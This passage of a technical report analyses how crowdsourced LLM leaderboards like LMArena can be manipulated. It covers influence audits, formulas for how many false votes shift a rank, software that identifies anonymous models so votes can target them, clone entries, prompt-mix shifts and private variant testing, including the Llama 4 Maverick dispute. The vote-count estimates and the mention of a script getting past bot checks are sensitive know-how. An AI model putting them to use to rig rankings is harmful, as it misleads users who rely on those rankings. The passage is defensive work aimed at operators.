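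The teams also estimate influence slightly differently. Oyarhoseini and colleagues divide the estimated effect of a removal by 1 − h, where h is the vote's leverage, a measure of how much the Hessian depends on that one vote. In the three-model example, a battle between A and B has a leverage of 0.0085, so the correction changes the estimate from 2.67 points to 2.69. The leverages of all votes add up to the number of free scores in the fit, so the average on Arena 55k is 63/57,477, or about 0.001. A correction that small can hardly change a result from two votes to five.

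Neither paper explains the difference. The teams' counts match on three datasets, and the MIT count is lower on the other four. If both teams had started from identical ratings, nearly the same votes would have been at the top of both lists, and the second fit would have shown the same change. The most likely cause is therefore an undocumented difference in the data preparation or the code.

The search that produced the WebDev Arena count of 179 removals seems to have missed a smaller set. The Waterloo results show 1.5 to 2 times as many removals as reversals on the other six datasets, but 15 times as many on WebDev Arena. The MIT team's count of 18 removals is much closer to the usual ratio.

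Every count in the table is an upper limit, because a set of votes that size changed the order in that team's fit but a smaller set may exist. An operator should use the smallest number that any search finds, and should run the search on the fit it publishes. LMArena's current code gives extra weight to models with few battles, which neither audit did, so a vote on one of those models may matter more in the live ranking than in either audit.

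### Deleting a whole model

A ranking can also change without any false votes if a site deletes a model and all its battles. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used the influence scores to find the model whose deletion would change each ranking most, then deleted it and refitted the rest. On Arena 55k, this removed 6.2% of the votes. Twenty-eight of the remaining models changed rank, one by ten places, and the top ten had five changes in membership.

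The number of votes deleted does not reliably predict how much the ranking changes. On MT-bench, deleting a model that accounted for 30.3% of the votes did not move any other model in the ranking. Across the datasets, deleting models with more battles tended to have more effect, but the correlation was only 0.41.

Deleting a model can change the gaps between the others because the fit also compares them through their records against that model. In the first section's example, where every pair finished 22 to 8, deleting C would leave only A's direct record against B and raise A's lead over B from 120 points to 176. An operator who sees a sudden reshuffle should check whether someone has retired a model before looking for coordinated voting.

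### Is this just a near-tie?

Much of the evidence suggests that first place on Arena 55k was fragile because the top two models were almost level, and a near-tie flips easily in any honest poll. When Huang's team deleted every battle involving the runner-up, changing first place required removing 38 votes instead of two. Deleting the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63, still only 0.1% of the original votes. The basketball ranking, whose best teams are also close, was about as fragile as Arena's.

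Removing votes at random affects a ranking much less than removing chosen votes. The MIT team ran 100 trials on each dataset, removing a random 1% of the votes each time. The leader stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials on Arena 55k, and in every trial on the other eight datasets.

A ranking can depend on few votes even when the test allows for near-ties. Huang and colleagues repeated the audit with Arena's best possible rank, which lets models share first place when their confidence intervals overlap. On Arena 55k, removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place. Oyarhoseini's team used a stricter test, in which the lower of two neighbouring models had to finish with its entire interval above the other's. They applied it to one pair of neighbours in each dataset. For ranks 22 and 23 on Arena 55k, removing two votes changed the order, and removing 19 was enough to meet the stricter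 test.

Across the datasets, the strict test required about 13 times as many changes on average. The increase ranged from about five times as many removals on MT-bench to 114 times as many on WebDev Arena, where removals rose from three to 342 but reversals rose only from two to 23.

A lead can be statistically clear and still depend on a small share of the votes, which follows from the error formula for ratings. Suppose two models have n battles each against equally strong opponents. Removing one of the leader's wins lowers its rating by about 347/n points, so removing roughly g × n/347 wins erases a lead of g points. If the removed wins are upsets, the number needed can fall by up to half.

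| Lead (points) | Battles per model for a clear lead | Approximate margin (votes) | Share of the leader's battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19,000 | 380 | 2% |
| 1 | 930,000 | 2,700 | 0.3% |

More votes make smaller leads statistically clear, and those leads depend on smaller shares of the data. The researchers likewise report in the abstract of a 2026 keynote on *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that sensitivity depends on the signal-to-noise ratio and does not disappear with more data.

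The conference slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* repeat a rule of thumb from earlier research, that a conclusion is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. The rule is too crude for judging exposure to false votes. Two votes and 2,700 votes can both be less than 1% of the data, but one careless visitor could cast two, while casting 2,700 would take a campaign.

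Worst-case removal also differs from an attack because the auditor sees every vote and chooses which to delete, whereas a manipulator cannot delete anyone else's votes. Counting the added votes needed to change a rank comes closer to modeling an attack, but it still assumes that the manipulator chooses both models in each battle. A live site draws the models itself, so a real campaign usually needs more votes than this count. Estimating how many more requires simulated attacks.

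An operator can compare the margin with the voting records. If first place has a margin of nine added votes and one account has cast 40 votes on the top two models, that account could have decided the result, whatever its motives. The audit also identifies particular votes to inspect. It doesn't justify deleting them, because an influential vote is often an honest vote for the lower-ranked model, and removing such votes would discard evidence against the site's own ranking.

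## Estimating how many false votes an attacker needs

An attacker on a live site cannot choose which models are paired, so we need to estimate both how many false votes must be counted and how many battles the attacker must go through to cast them. A short formula gives a first estimate of both, and four research groups have simulated whole campaigns on old voting data.

### A rule for the number of votes

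Take a model with n battles against equally strong opponents, and suppose the opponents' ratings stay fixed. A false win for this model has a surprise of 1/2. The n battles hold its score in place with n/4 units of information, so the false win raises the score by (1/2) ÷ (n/4) = 2/n. Multiplying by 173.7 converts this to 347/n rating points. Gaining g points therefore takes about

false wins = g × n / 347.

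Raising a model's rating by five points takes about 43 false wins if the model has 3,000 battles and about 1,440 if it has 100,000. False losses lower a rating at the same rate.

The standard error of the same rating is 347/√n, so moving it by one standard error takes √n false wins. That is 55 false wins for a model with 3,000 battles (1.8% of its votes) and 316 for one with 100,000 (0.3%). So few are enough because false votes all move the rating in the same direction, while honest voters' errors partly cancel.

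The number of battles an attacker needs is the number of false votes divided by the share of battles in which the target model appears. If models are drawn evenly from a pool of 129, the number in the largest simulations, each appears in about one battle in 65. The 43 false wins then take about 2,800 battles, and the 1,440 take about 93,000.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule is a straight-line approximation, and it underestimates the cost of large moves. A model with n/2 wins and n/2 losses that receives k false wins has odds of (n/2 + k) to n/2. Its rating gain is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of those odds, so the exact number is

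false wins = (n/2) × (10^(g/400) − 1).

For 5 points on 3,000 battles, this gives 44 false votes, almost the same as the rule. For 100 points, it gives 1,167, while the rule gives 865.

The effect of a false vote also depends on how often the model wins. If a model wins a share p of its battles against similar opponents, each false win adds 173.7/(p × n) points. A model that wins 64% of the time gains only 271/n, because another win is expected, while one that wins 36% gains 482/n. These figures swap for false losses, so the stronger model loses 482/n points per vote. An attacker therefore needs fewer votes to lower a dominant leader's score than to raise it by the same amount.

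Treating opponents' ratings as fixed introduces some error. A false win over the model just above the target also lowers that model's rating, so if both have n battles, the gap closes by about 694/n points instead of 347/n. For a false win over any other model, this error is small when the table has many models. Because Arena reweights votes, the n in the formula is only roughly the number of battles.

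For four of the Arena tables described in the first section, the exact formula gives a quick estimate of how many false losses would bring the leader level with second place. The estimate assumes equally strong opponents, an even draw and no filtering.

| Ranking | Lead (points) | Votes on the leader | False losses needed | Battles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language, December 2025 | 1 | 179 | 1 | 90 |
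| One professional category, December 2025 | 8 | 1,030 | 25 | 3,300 |
| Text-to-video, May 2026 | 22 | 22,185 | 1,500 | 29,000 |
| Search, March 2026 | 35 | 16,183 | 1,800 | 21,000 |

An attacker needs more false losses to displace the search leader than the video leader. Getting those losses takes fewer battles, though, because the search table has only 23 models and each comes up more often.

### Why hidden names are weak protection

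A target-only attacker casts false votes only in battles that include the model whose rank they want to change. Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this, because their answers differ enough for software to tell many of them apart. Huang tested 22 models and reported accuracy above 95% for most of them, on test sets in which the target model had written half the answers.

Fleisig and colleagues tested ten models on real Arena answers, a quarter of which came from the target model. They measured precision, the share of answers attributed to the target that it had actually written. Precision was above 80% for six of the seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and slightly lower for the seventh. It was about 40% to 50% for the three proprietary OpenAI models, while guessing would give 25%.

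These results differ less than they seem to. A detector that is right 95% of the time, both when the target is present and when it is absent, would have a precision of 86% if the target wrote a quarter of the answers. On a site with 129 models, the same detector would have much lower precision. In 1,000 battles, the target would appear about 16 times, and the detector would find 15 of those appearances but also raise about 49 false alarms.

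A detector's false alarms do little to protect the ranking, because the undeserved wins they cause are spread across many models and largely cancel out. Huang simulated lifting a bottom-ranked model 50 places with detectors of different quality. When accuracy fell from 100% to 90%, the votes needed rose from 1,246 to 1,383 and the battles from 80,000 to 100,000. Anonymity that limits detectors to 90% accuracy therefore increases the number of battles an attacker needs by a quarter. A developer promoting its own model has an easier task than an outsider, because it knows more about how that model writes.

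### The first estimate, from 2024

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) warned early on, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, that a modest share of false votes could move a model several places. They used Arena 55k, the public sample from the previous section, and assumed that an attacker had cast a given percentage of the votes, choosing the target model whenever software recognised it. When the attacker cast 10% of the votes, Llama-2-7B rose from 21st to 17th, Llama-2-13B from 39th to 28th, and Mistral-7B from 36th to 29th. At 1%, two models rose by two or three places and the third fell by two, so the effect was hard to distinguish from chance.

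The abstract gives ranking changes of up to five places. That figure matches a separate test in which careless voters cast random votes. The false votes had a larger effect.

A tenth of the sample is about 5,700 votes, but a target-only attacker can use only the battles that include the target. The three models together appear in less than a tenth of all battles, so their gains probably came from fewer than 600 false votes in total. If a model wins half its battles and an attacker controls the votes in a tenth of them, its share of wins rises from 50% to 55%, which raises its rating by 35 points. The gain is the same whether the model has 300 battles or 30,000.

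Zhao and her co-authors also ran the only live test among these studies. On 13 October 2024 their script sent 100 prompts to Arena and got past its bot checks to vote. It cast only ties, to avoid favouring any model. The test shows that a script could submit votes at that time, but not whether Arena later discarded them.

In the live test, a fifth of the answers came from two Yi-Lightning models, split equally between them. Their developer released both models two days later. Each battle shows two answers, so each model appeared in up to one battle in five. At that rate, giving one of them 43 false wins takes about 215 battles instead of 2,800. New models are the easiest targets because they have few honest votes to outweigh and appear often.

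### Target-only voting on 1.7 million votes

Yangsibo Huang and twelve co-authors, three of them from Arena's team, simulated target-only voting on a much larger record of 1,670,250 votes by 477,322 users. The simulated attacker voted when a 95% accurate detector flagged the target and skipped the battle otherwise. The researchers refitted the ratings after every 1,000 interactions. An interaction is any prompt the attacker sends, whether or not a vote follows, so here it corresponds to one battle.

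| Target | Honest votes on it | Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 77,509 | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
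| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The abstract gives a figure of roughly a thousand votes, but the table shows that the number varies widely. The paper also states that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, yet it took 3,125 false votes to move GPT-4o, which had the most honest votes of the top five, from third to fourth.

LLaMA-13B took few false votes to move because it had few real votes, not because its neighbours were close. By the exact formula, 381 false wins on 2,443 battles add about 47 points, while the 3,127 that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place add about 21. The real difference is probably larger, since a weak model gains more from each false win.

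The same data allow a check of the formula. Lifting the lower of two neighbouring models and pushing down the higher one must close the same gap, so the two vote counts should imply the same number of points:

| Neighbouring ranks | Gap implied by lifting the lower model | Gap implied by lowering the higher model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 and 4 | 21 | 13 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 3 |

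The estimates agree well for two of the pairs and differ by up to a factor of two for the others. An operator who knows only a model's rating and number of battles should allow for an error of that size.

Most rows have about 65 interactions per vote, as expected with 129 models. The exception is GPT-4o mini, for which Huang lists 1,401 votes but only 30,000 interactions for a rise from fourth to second. The usual ratio would give about 90,000 interactions, so the 30,000 is probably a mistake.

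The steady ratio also suggests that the published vote counts leave out false alarms. If the detector wrongly reported the target in 5% of the other battles, an attacker who went through 206,000 battles would cast about 10,000 mistaken votes on top of the 3,127 useful ones. Such a campaign would leave about four times as many votes in the log as the table implies, so a site would have more of the attacker's votes to find.

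### Any-pair voting

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears skips more than 98% of the battles on a large site. Votes on other models can also change the target's rank, as the three-model example in the first section showed. Min and colleagues studied how much an attacker could gain by voting in those battles too.

Much of the benefit comes from lowering rivals' ratings. If all models are equally strong and have met equally often, a false win for model C over model B lowers B's rating by about 347/n points and leaves the target's rating unchanged. If B ranks just above the target, this narrows the gap between them as much as a win for the target over a model other than B.

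Min's team described each attacker by four conditions:

- whether the attacker has the full log of past votes or only the published ratings
- whether the attacker knows which models are in a battle
- whether the attacker knows how often the site draws each model
- whether other visitors are voting at the same time

An attacker on the real Arena faces the harder version of every condition except perhaps the first, because Arena has released part of its log. The main tests used the easy version of all four conditions, drawing evenly from 129 models. The table gives the average number of ranks gained by six models that started around 92nd place. Min and colleagues count every battle as a "vote", including those the attacker skips, so their votes correspond to Huang's interactions.

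| Battles | Target-only | Any-pair, with the vote log | Any-pair, with published ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 | 21 |

At 20,000 battles, any-pair voting gains twice as many ranks as target-only voting. In a further test where the site never drew the target, any-pair voting still gained five or six ranks, about as many as target-only voting gained from battles with the target. This suggests that the extra ranks come from battles without the target, and that the gains from the two kinds of battles roughly add together.

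The target-only attacker gained more ranks per vote cast. Only about 310 of 20,000 evenly drawn battles include the target, so this attacker gained five ranks with about 310 votes, while the any-pair attacker gained ten with up to 20,000. Limiting battles per account therefore hurts target-only voting most, while limiting votes hurts any-pair voting most.

According to the conference abstract, hundreds of new votes are enough to improve a model's ranking. The smallest campaign in the table took 5,000 battles to gain five ranks, or about 1,000 per rank, so hundreds of votes could plausibly raise a model by one place in that part of the ranking.

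Places near the top take more false votes to reach. When Min's team repeated the test on the 22 models from Huang's study, any-pair voting raised the target model two ranks on average, and target-only voting raised it one. GPT-4o mini stayed fourth under every method, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth at most, but GPT-4-1106-preview jumped from 12th to 5th. Huang's attacker needed 322 votes to lift Claude to fourth, which is consistent with Min's test, where an attacker with about 310 target battles narrowly failed to do so.

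Harder conditions reduced the attacker's gains but did not eliminate them. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, target-only voting gained two ranks instead of five, and any-pair voting gained four to six instead of ten. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the campaign reduced the attacker's gain by about one rank on average. Those votes equaled only a fifteenth of the votes already in the pool, so this result is weak evidence for what would happen with a new model whose honest votes may double within weeks.

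The test closest to a real campaign used 25 models, about 23,000 votes on English prompts and an imperfect classifier to identify the models. Any-pair voting raised the target by about five ranks on average when the attacker had the vote log, and by about three with only the published ratings. Target-only voting raised it by fewer than two, even though the researchers assumed the attacker could identify the target perfectly. The vote log had made almost no difference in the large pool, so sites should consider the size of the table when deciding whether to publish individual votes.

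### How the number grows with the pool

Fleisig and colleagues tested any-pair voting on a sample of more than 100,000 Arena votes and 55 models, about the size of Arena's smaller tables for code and search. They allowed up to 10,000 false votes for each target model. The largest rise was 20 places, 23 models rose by more than ten places, and eight reached the top five. A simpler voting method that needs far less computing raised models by at most 15 places but brought 15 of them into the top five.

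Many models rose two or three places with fewer than 2,000 false votes, under 2% of the total. The best predictor of how far a model could climb was the number of rivals rated up to 50 points above it, because a model with more rivals just ahead passes more of them with each point it gains. The models in second to fourth place were among the hardest to move, partly because they had been in more battles.

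The team then varied the sample from a quarter to twice its original size, keeping false votes at about 10%. The largest gain in rank stayed about the same. The number of false votes an attacker needs therefore grows in proportion to the total number of votes, so manipulating a site with ten times as many votes takes ten times as many false ones.

The result follows from the rule g × n / 347 when the gaps stay the same. The experiment's design kept them nearly the same, because the researchers built samples larger than the original by redrawing existing votes. A real site adds models as it grows, and the gaps shrink as new models rank between old ones. This may be why Min's team gained five ranks with only 5,000 battles in a pool of about 1.5 million votes (a third of one percent), while Fleisig's team needed up to 2% of votes to gain two or three.

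The number of false votes needed to raise a new model's rating also depends mainly on how many battles that model has had. A model that entered last week and has 3,000 battles gains 5 points from about 43 false wins, because honest votes on other models do almost nothing to stabilize its rating. An estimate based on the whole pool, such as 2% of the 9.2 million votes in Arena's text table, would be about 185,000 votes, which is far too high for this model.

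### What the simulations assume

| Study | Votes in the pool | Models | Voting method | Identification of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | about 55,000 | 64 | Target-only | Imperfect |
| Huang | 1,670,250 | 129 | Target-only | 95% accurate |
| Min and colleagues | about 1.7 million | 129 | Both | Perfect in the main tests |
| Fleisig and colleagues | over 100,000 | 55 | Any-pair | Perfect |

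All four studies estimated changes in rank offline from old Arena votes, which they assumed were honest. If earlier manipulation had distorted those votes, the simulations would have started from a distorted ranking, and the results would not have shown this.

The influence audit by Oyarhoseini and colleagues reports that promoting or demoting a chosen model takes fewer votes than Min's team found, but it assumes the attacker can choose which models are paired. Its count for first place on Arena 55k is nine added votes. If pairs were drawn evenly from 64 models, an attacker who couldn't choose them would see a particular pair on average once in 2,016 battles.

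The main results also leave out the site's defences, so they count votes that reach the ranking, not votes that an attacker submits. If a share s gets through, the rule becomes

false votes submitted = g × n / (347 × s).

If only one in ten submitted votes counts (s = 0.1), an attacker who needs 43 counted votes must submit 430. No study has measured s on a live site. The section "Screening single voters for abnormal votes" covers offline tests of filters, and "Making false votes expensive" covers what each submitted vote costs.

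In a note in Huang's January 2025 paper, Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. This was before the Reddit account of that spring. Arena could also only report attempts it had detected, and a campaign of 43 votes spread over several accounts might not stand out in a log of millions.

The identification results may also be out of date. Huang's 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has published a comparable test on the models that now lead the table, whose styles may be more alike or more distinct. Arena has also changed its calculation to correct for style and for which side an answer appears on. The one test of such a correction, in which Min's team repeated the 25-model campaign on a ranking adjusted for answer length, gave mixed results. Any-pair voting still gained about four ranks or more on average, and the adjustment made one model, Vicuna-7B,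 easier to promote, raising its gain from 9 places to as many as 13.

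## Checking which models are entered and which prompts are asked

The campaigns simulated so far rely on dishonest votes. Rankings can also shift when every vote is honest, because they depend on which models are entered and what people ask them. A developer can enter extra models, test many versions and publish only the one that happens to score highest, or get people to ask questions that suit its model.

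Checking voters does not reveal manipulation through extra models or carefully chosen prompts. The visitors who vote on an extra model are ordinary users, and someone who chooses prompts carefully can still judge the answers as anyone else would. Operators have to check the list of models and the mix of prompts instead.

### How a third model can reverse two others

In a Borda count, each voter ranks all n candidates. A first place earns n points, a second place n − 1, and so on. Each voter therefore gives a candidate one point more than the number of candidates ranked below it. Apart from that extra point per voter, a candidate's total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters.

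A Bradley-Terry fit ranks models in the same order as a Borda count if every pair of models meets equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this in 2024, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, as in the first section's worked example. If A has a higher score than B, A is expected to win more often than B against any other model, and to win more than half of its battles with B. A must therefore have more actual wins in total. A live site draws pairs unevenly, so the two orders match only approximately.

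A small example shows a known weakness of the Borda count. Suppose 100 people vote once on each pair of models. Between A and B, 45 prefer A and 55 prefer B, so B leads by 35 rating points. Someone then enters model C, which resembles A but is slightly worse. The 45 people who like A's style rank the models A, C, B, and the other 55 rank them B, A, C. A therefore beats C by 100 to 0, while B beats C by only 55 to 45.

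| Model | Wins without C | Wins with C | Wins with C and one copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 145 | 245 |
| B | 55 | 110 | 165 |

With C in the table, A leads B by 92 points, even though nobody changed their mind about A and B and all 300 votes are sincere. Each further copy of C adds 100 wins for A and 55 for B.

The reversal happens because one score per model cannot describe these voters' preferences. B beats A, and A always beats C, so a Bradley-Terry model would predict that B beats C easily, yet C wins 45% of their battles. If all votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, adding C would not change the expected order of A and B. An operator can therefore look for pairs whose results differ widely from the fit's predictions, since a new entry can shift the other models' rankings through those pairs.

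### Entering copies of helpful models

Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the same Arena sample they used for any-pair voting. For each target, they searched for the model whose copies would help it most, added up to ten copies of that model and its battles, and refitted the ratings. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7. As with any-pair voting, models with many rivals just above them tended to gain most.

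The test may overstate what a real campaign would achieve. An average model in the sample has about 3,600 battles, so ten copies add about 36,000 battles to the original 100,000. Each copy also repeats the original's results exactly, including any lucky ones, whereas a real copy would be judged by new voters.

A company also needs the site's permission to enter models. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, admits only "first-party foundation models", a condition missing from the version Arena published in April 2026. The condition should stop a company from entering copies of someone else's model, but not from entering several similar models of its own.

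Ordinary entries also shift other models. Fleisig's team compared Arena 55k rankings with and without each family of related models and found that adding a family moved some unrelated models by up to four places. Part of this is chance, because removing a family also removes many votes. But for 38% of models, adding or removing one other model gave a bigger boost than removing the same number of battles at random. An operator can run the same test by leaving out each developer's models in turn and checking whether the order of the top places changes.

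### Choosing prompts that suit a model

Most models are better at some subjects or languages than others. Someone who wants to promote a model can ask only the kinds of questions it handles well and vote honestly, without needing to work out which model wrote which answer.

Suppose A wins 48% of its battles against B in most languages, but 70% in one language that makes up 2% of prompts. Overall, A wins 48.4%. Its win rate reaches 50% when that language makes up 9.1% of prompts, since 0.909 × 48 + 0.091 × 70 = 50. In a pool of 100,000 votes, that takes about 7,800 extra prompts in the language.

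For each model, Fleisig's team found the language in which it ranked highest, then added up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka-core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian prompts. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some ranks.

Luck probably explains part of these gains too. The team included any language with at least 20 battles, so it may have repeated a handful of results hundreds of times. Models whose best language had few battles tended to gain most, as expected if chance drove the rise. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results of a second test, in which models still rose by up to 14 places. That test sorted prompts by broad traits such as creativity, domain knowledge and mathematics, which probably cover far more battles.

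Copying models and choosing prompts together raised one model by 45 places. That was exceptional, since only nine models rose by more than ten.

A gradual increase in mathematics questions is harder to notice than a sudden wave of Hungarian prompts. The mix of honest prompts also changes a great deal. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Russian prompts grew from 1% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese table, and fell to 6.2% by January 2025. Changes made by the site can shift the mix too. When Arena began counting votes from converted chat sessions in May 2026, it reported that these sessions contained longer and harder prompts and more coding.

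Changes in the mix of prompts affect rankings more when some models have been retired. In a simulation by Singh's team, four models competed in 2,000 battles while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking, because that model's results came almost entirely from the earlier type of task.

To check whether a change in the mix of prompts affected the ratings, an operator can reweight this month's votes to match last month's mix of languages and subjects, then refit the ratings. If a model's lead disappears, the next step is to find out who sent the additional prompts. Some counting rules limit the weight of any one group of prompts, as the section "Choosing a counting rule that limits false votes" explains.

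### Entering the same model more than once

A developer can also enter identical copies of its own model, called clones, and benefit from whichever copy is luckiest. Hays and colleagues studied this in a setting that favours the existing system. They assumed that all votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that every pair of models meets the same number of times, and that each developer decides only how many copies of its models to enter. In this setting, a developer gains when one of its models ranks first in a table that matters to it, such as the overall table or one for open-weight models.

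A clone gives the developer another chance at a lucky result, which always helps. It also adds an opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt but has little effect when there are many models and votes. The researchers proved that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, entering another copy benefits the developer whenever the model has a real chance of coming first and the developer is not already sure to win.

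Entering several copies of a model can greatly raise a developer's chance of first place. If n developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 1/n chance. If one of them enters k copies instead, its chance becomes k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, five copies raise the chance from 10% to 36%, and ten copies raise it to 53%.

The researchers estimated the effect on Arena by treating its published scores from 1 January 2026 as true and simulating new votes. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were largest in the expert, coding and multi-turn categories, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and smaller in the main text table. Models at the very top or bottom gained almost nothing.

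The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. The site then caps each model's score at the lowest score of any model the developer placed above it. Suppose a developer enters two clones and ranks X above Y. If X scores 1,490 and Y scores 1,512, Y's score drops to 1,490. If the scores are reversed, both stand. Either way, the developer's best score is whatever X received, so entering a second copy gives the developer no extra chance at a higher score, and the site doesn't have to identify which models are clones.

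In simulations, this method removed nearly all the benefit of cloning, although some models still gained about two places. It also made the ranking more accurate unless developers ranked their own models very badly. But a developer whose weaker model could win a separate table has a reason to misreport its order, because an unlucky score for the stronger model would drag the weaker one down. The method also assumes all models enter at once. On a live site, a developer could enter one clone, see its score, then enter another and list it first, repeating this until one did well.

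### The gain from publishing the best of several variants

Private testing allows a similar selection without filling the public table with copies. The developer tests several versions under code names, sees their ratings and releases only one. If the versions are equally good and each has n battles, the published rating is too high on average by

expected gain = m(k) × 347/√n,

where m(k) is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution, and 347/√n is the standard error from the first section.

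| Variants tested (k) | m(k) | Gain with 1,000 battles each (points) | Gain with 3,000 battles each (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

The gain shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model starts with 1,000 test votes and a 22-point advantage from luck, another 3,000 votes reduce the advantage to 5.5 points. If the site discards the test votes at release, the advantage disappears at once.

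Part of the gain is genuine because real variants differ in quality. If the standard deviation of their true ratings equals the standard error, the top-scoring of ten variants with 1,000 battles each scores about 24 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, and the rest reflects how much more Arena's voters actually like it.

### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues started a public argument about this practice in April 2025. They disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta variants were in Arena's table for image questions. They found no private variants from academic laboratories.

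Arena replied point by point:

| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private tests | A few companies benefited from an unstated policy | Any developer may test, within capacity, under a policy public since March 2024 |
| Gain from private tests | About 100 points from ten variants | About 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero |
| Identical copies | One model entered twice scored 1,069 and 1,052 | The confidence intervals overlap |
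| Share of battle data | 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones | 40.9% for open models |
| Training on Arena data | Raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard by 112% | ArenaHard is 500 fixed prompts with a language model as judge |

Both sides are partly right about access. LMSYS's March 2024 policy described anonymous tests whose results went privately to the developer. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, so the earlier rules had evidently left this unclear. Arena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

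Arena's estimate of the gain is much closer to the 14 points that the table above gives for the same case. The 100-point figure comes from the paper's summary of a simulation, but the main text reports about 50 points from 20 variants. The two figures are inconsistent, because the gain cannot fall as the number of variants rises. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. By the multipliers above, a 50-point gain from 20 variants requires true and chance differences with a standard deviation of about 27 points. Nobody has published the spread among real private variants.

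The test with identical copies supports both sides. The copies scored 17 points apart, which is unremarkable when each score has an interval of about ±21, as Arena argued. But four other models ranked between them, and a developer who could choose which score to publish would have picked the higher one. Overlapping intervals offer less protection against this now that Arena gives every model a unique rank.

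The disagreement over data is mostly about how models are labelled. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%. Some companies still received far more data than others. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, and their most frequently shown models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the developer Reka.

More Arena data can help a developer prepare for the questions voters ask. Singh's team trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. This suggests that a developer can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving elsewhere, although Arena is right that it doesn't measure a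 change in Arena's own ranking.

Arena also defended the practice in principle, calling it a good thing to tune models to millions of people's preferences in a statement reported by the news site The Decoder. That answers the complaint about real differences between variants, but not the complaint about luck.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the current rules

In the best-known case, the ranked model differed from the one the public received. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", according to the launch text reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a developer, evidently Meta, that tested 27 private variants before one took second place.

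LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder reported that the model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

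There is no evidence that anyone cast false votes for the experimental version. Voters seem to have liked its answers, so filtering out every dishonest voter would still have left it near the top.

Under Arena's current policy, a developer that wants a score published before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once testing of a public model begins, the developer cannot stop it or withhold the score.

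Developers can still test as many variants as Arena has room for, receive the results privately and withdraw any variant. Arena tells visitors that this lets their votes influence which models go forward. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time, and to publish every score, but its policy requires neither. The section "Setting the conditions for publishing a rank" covers what a site should disclose.

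In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every model tested before release, but it requires only "enough fresh votes", with no number specified. An operator who keeps the votes from before and after release can check for selection by fitting a separate rating to each set. For the best of 27 equal variants with 1,000 test votes each, the post-release rating should be about 22 points lower.

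## Making false votes expensive

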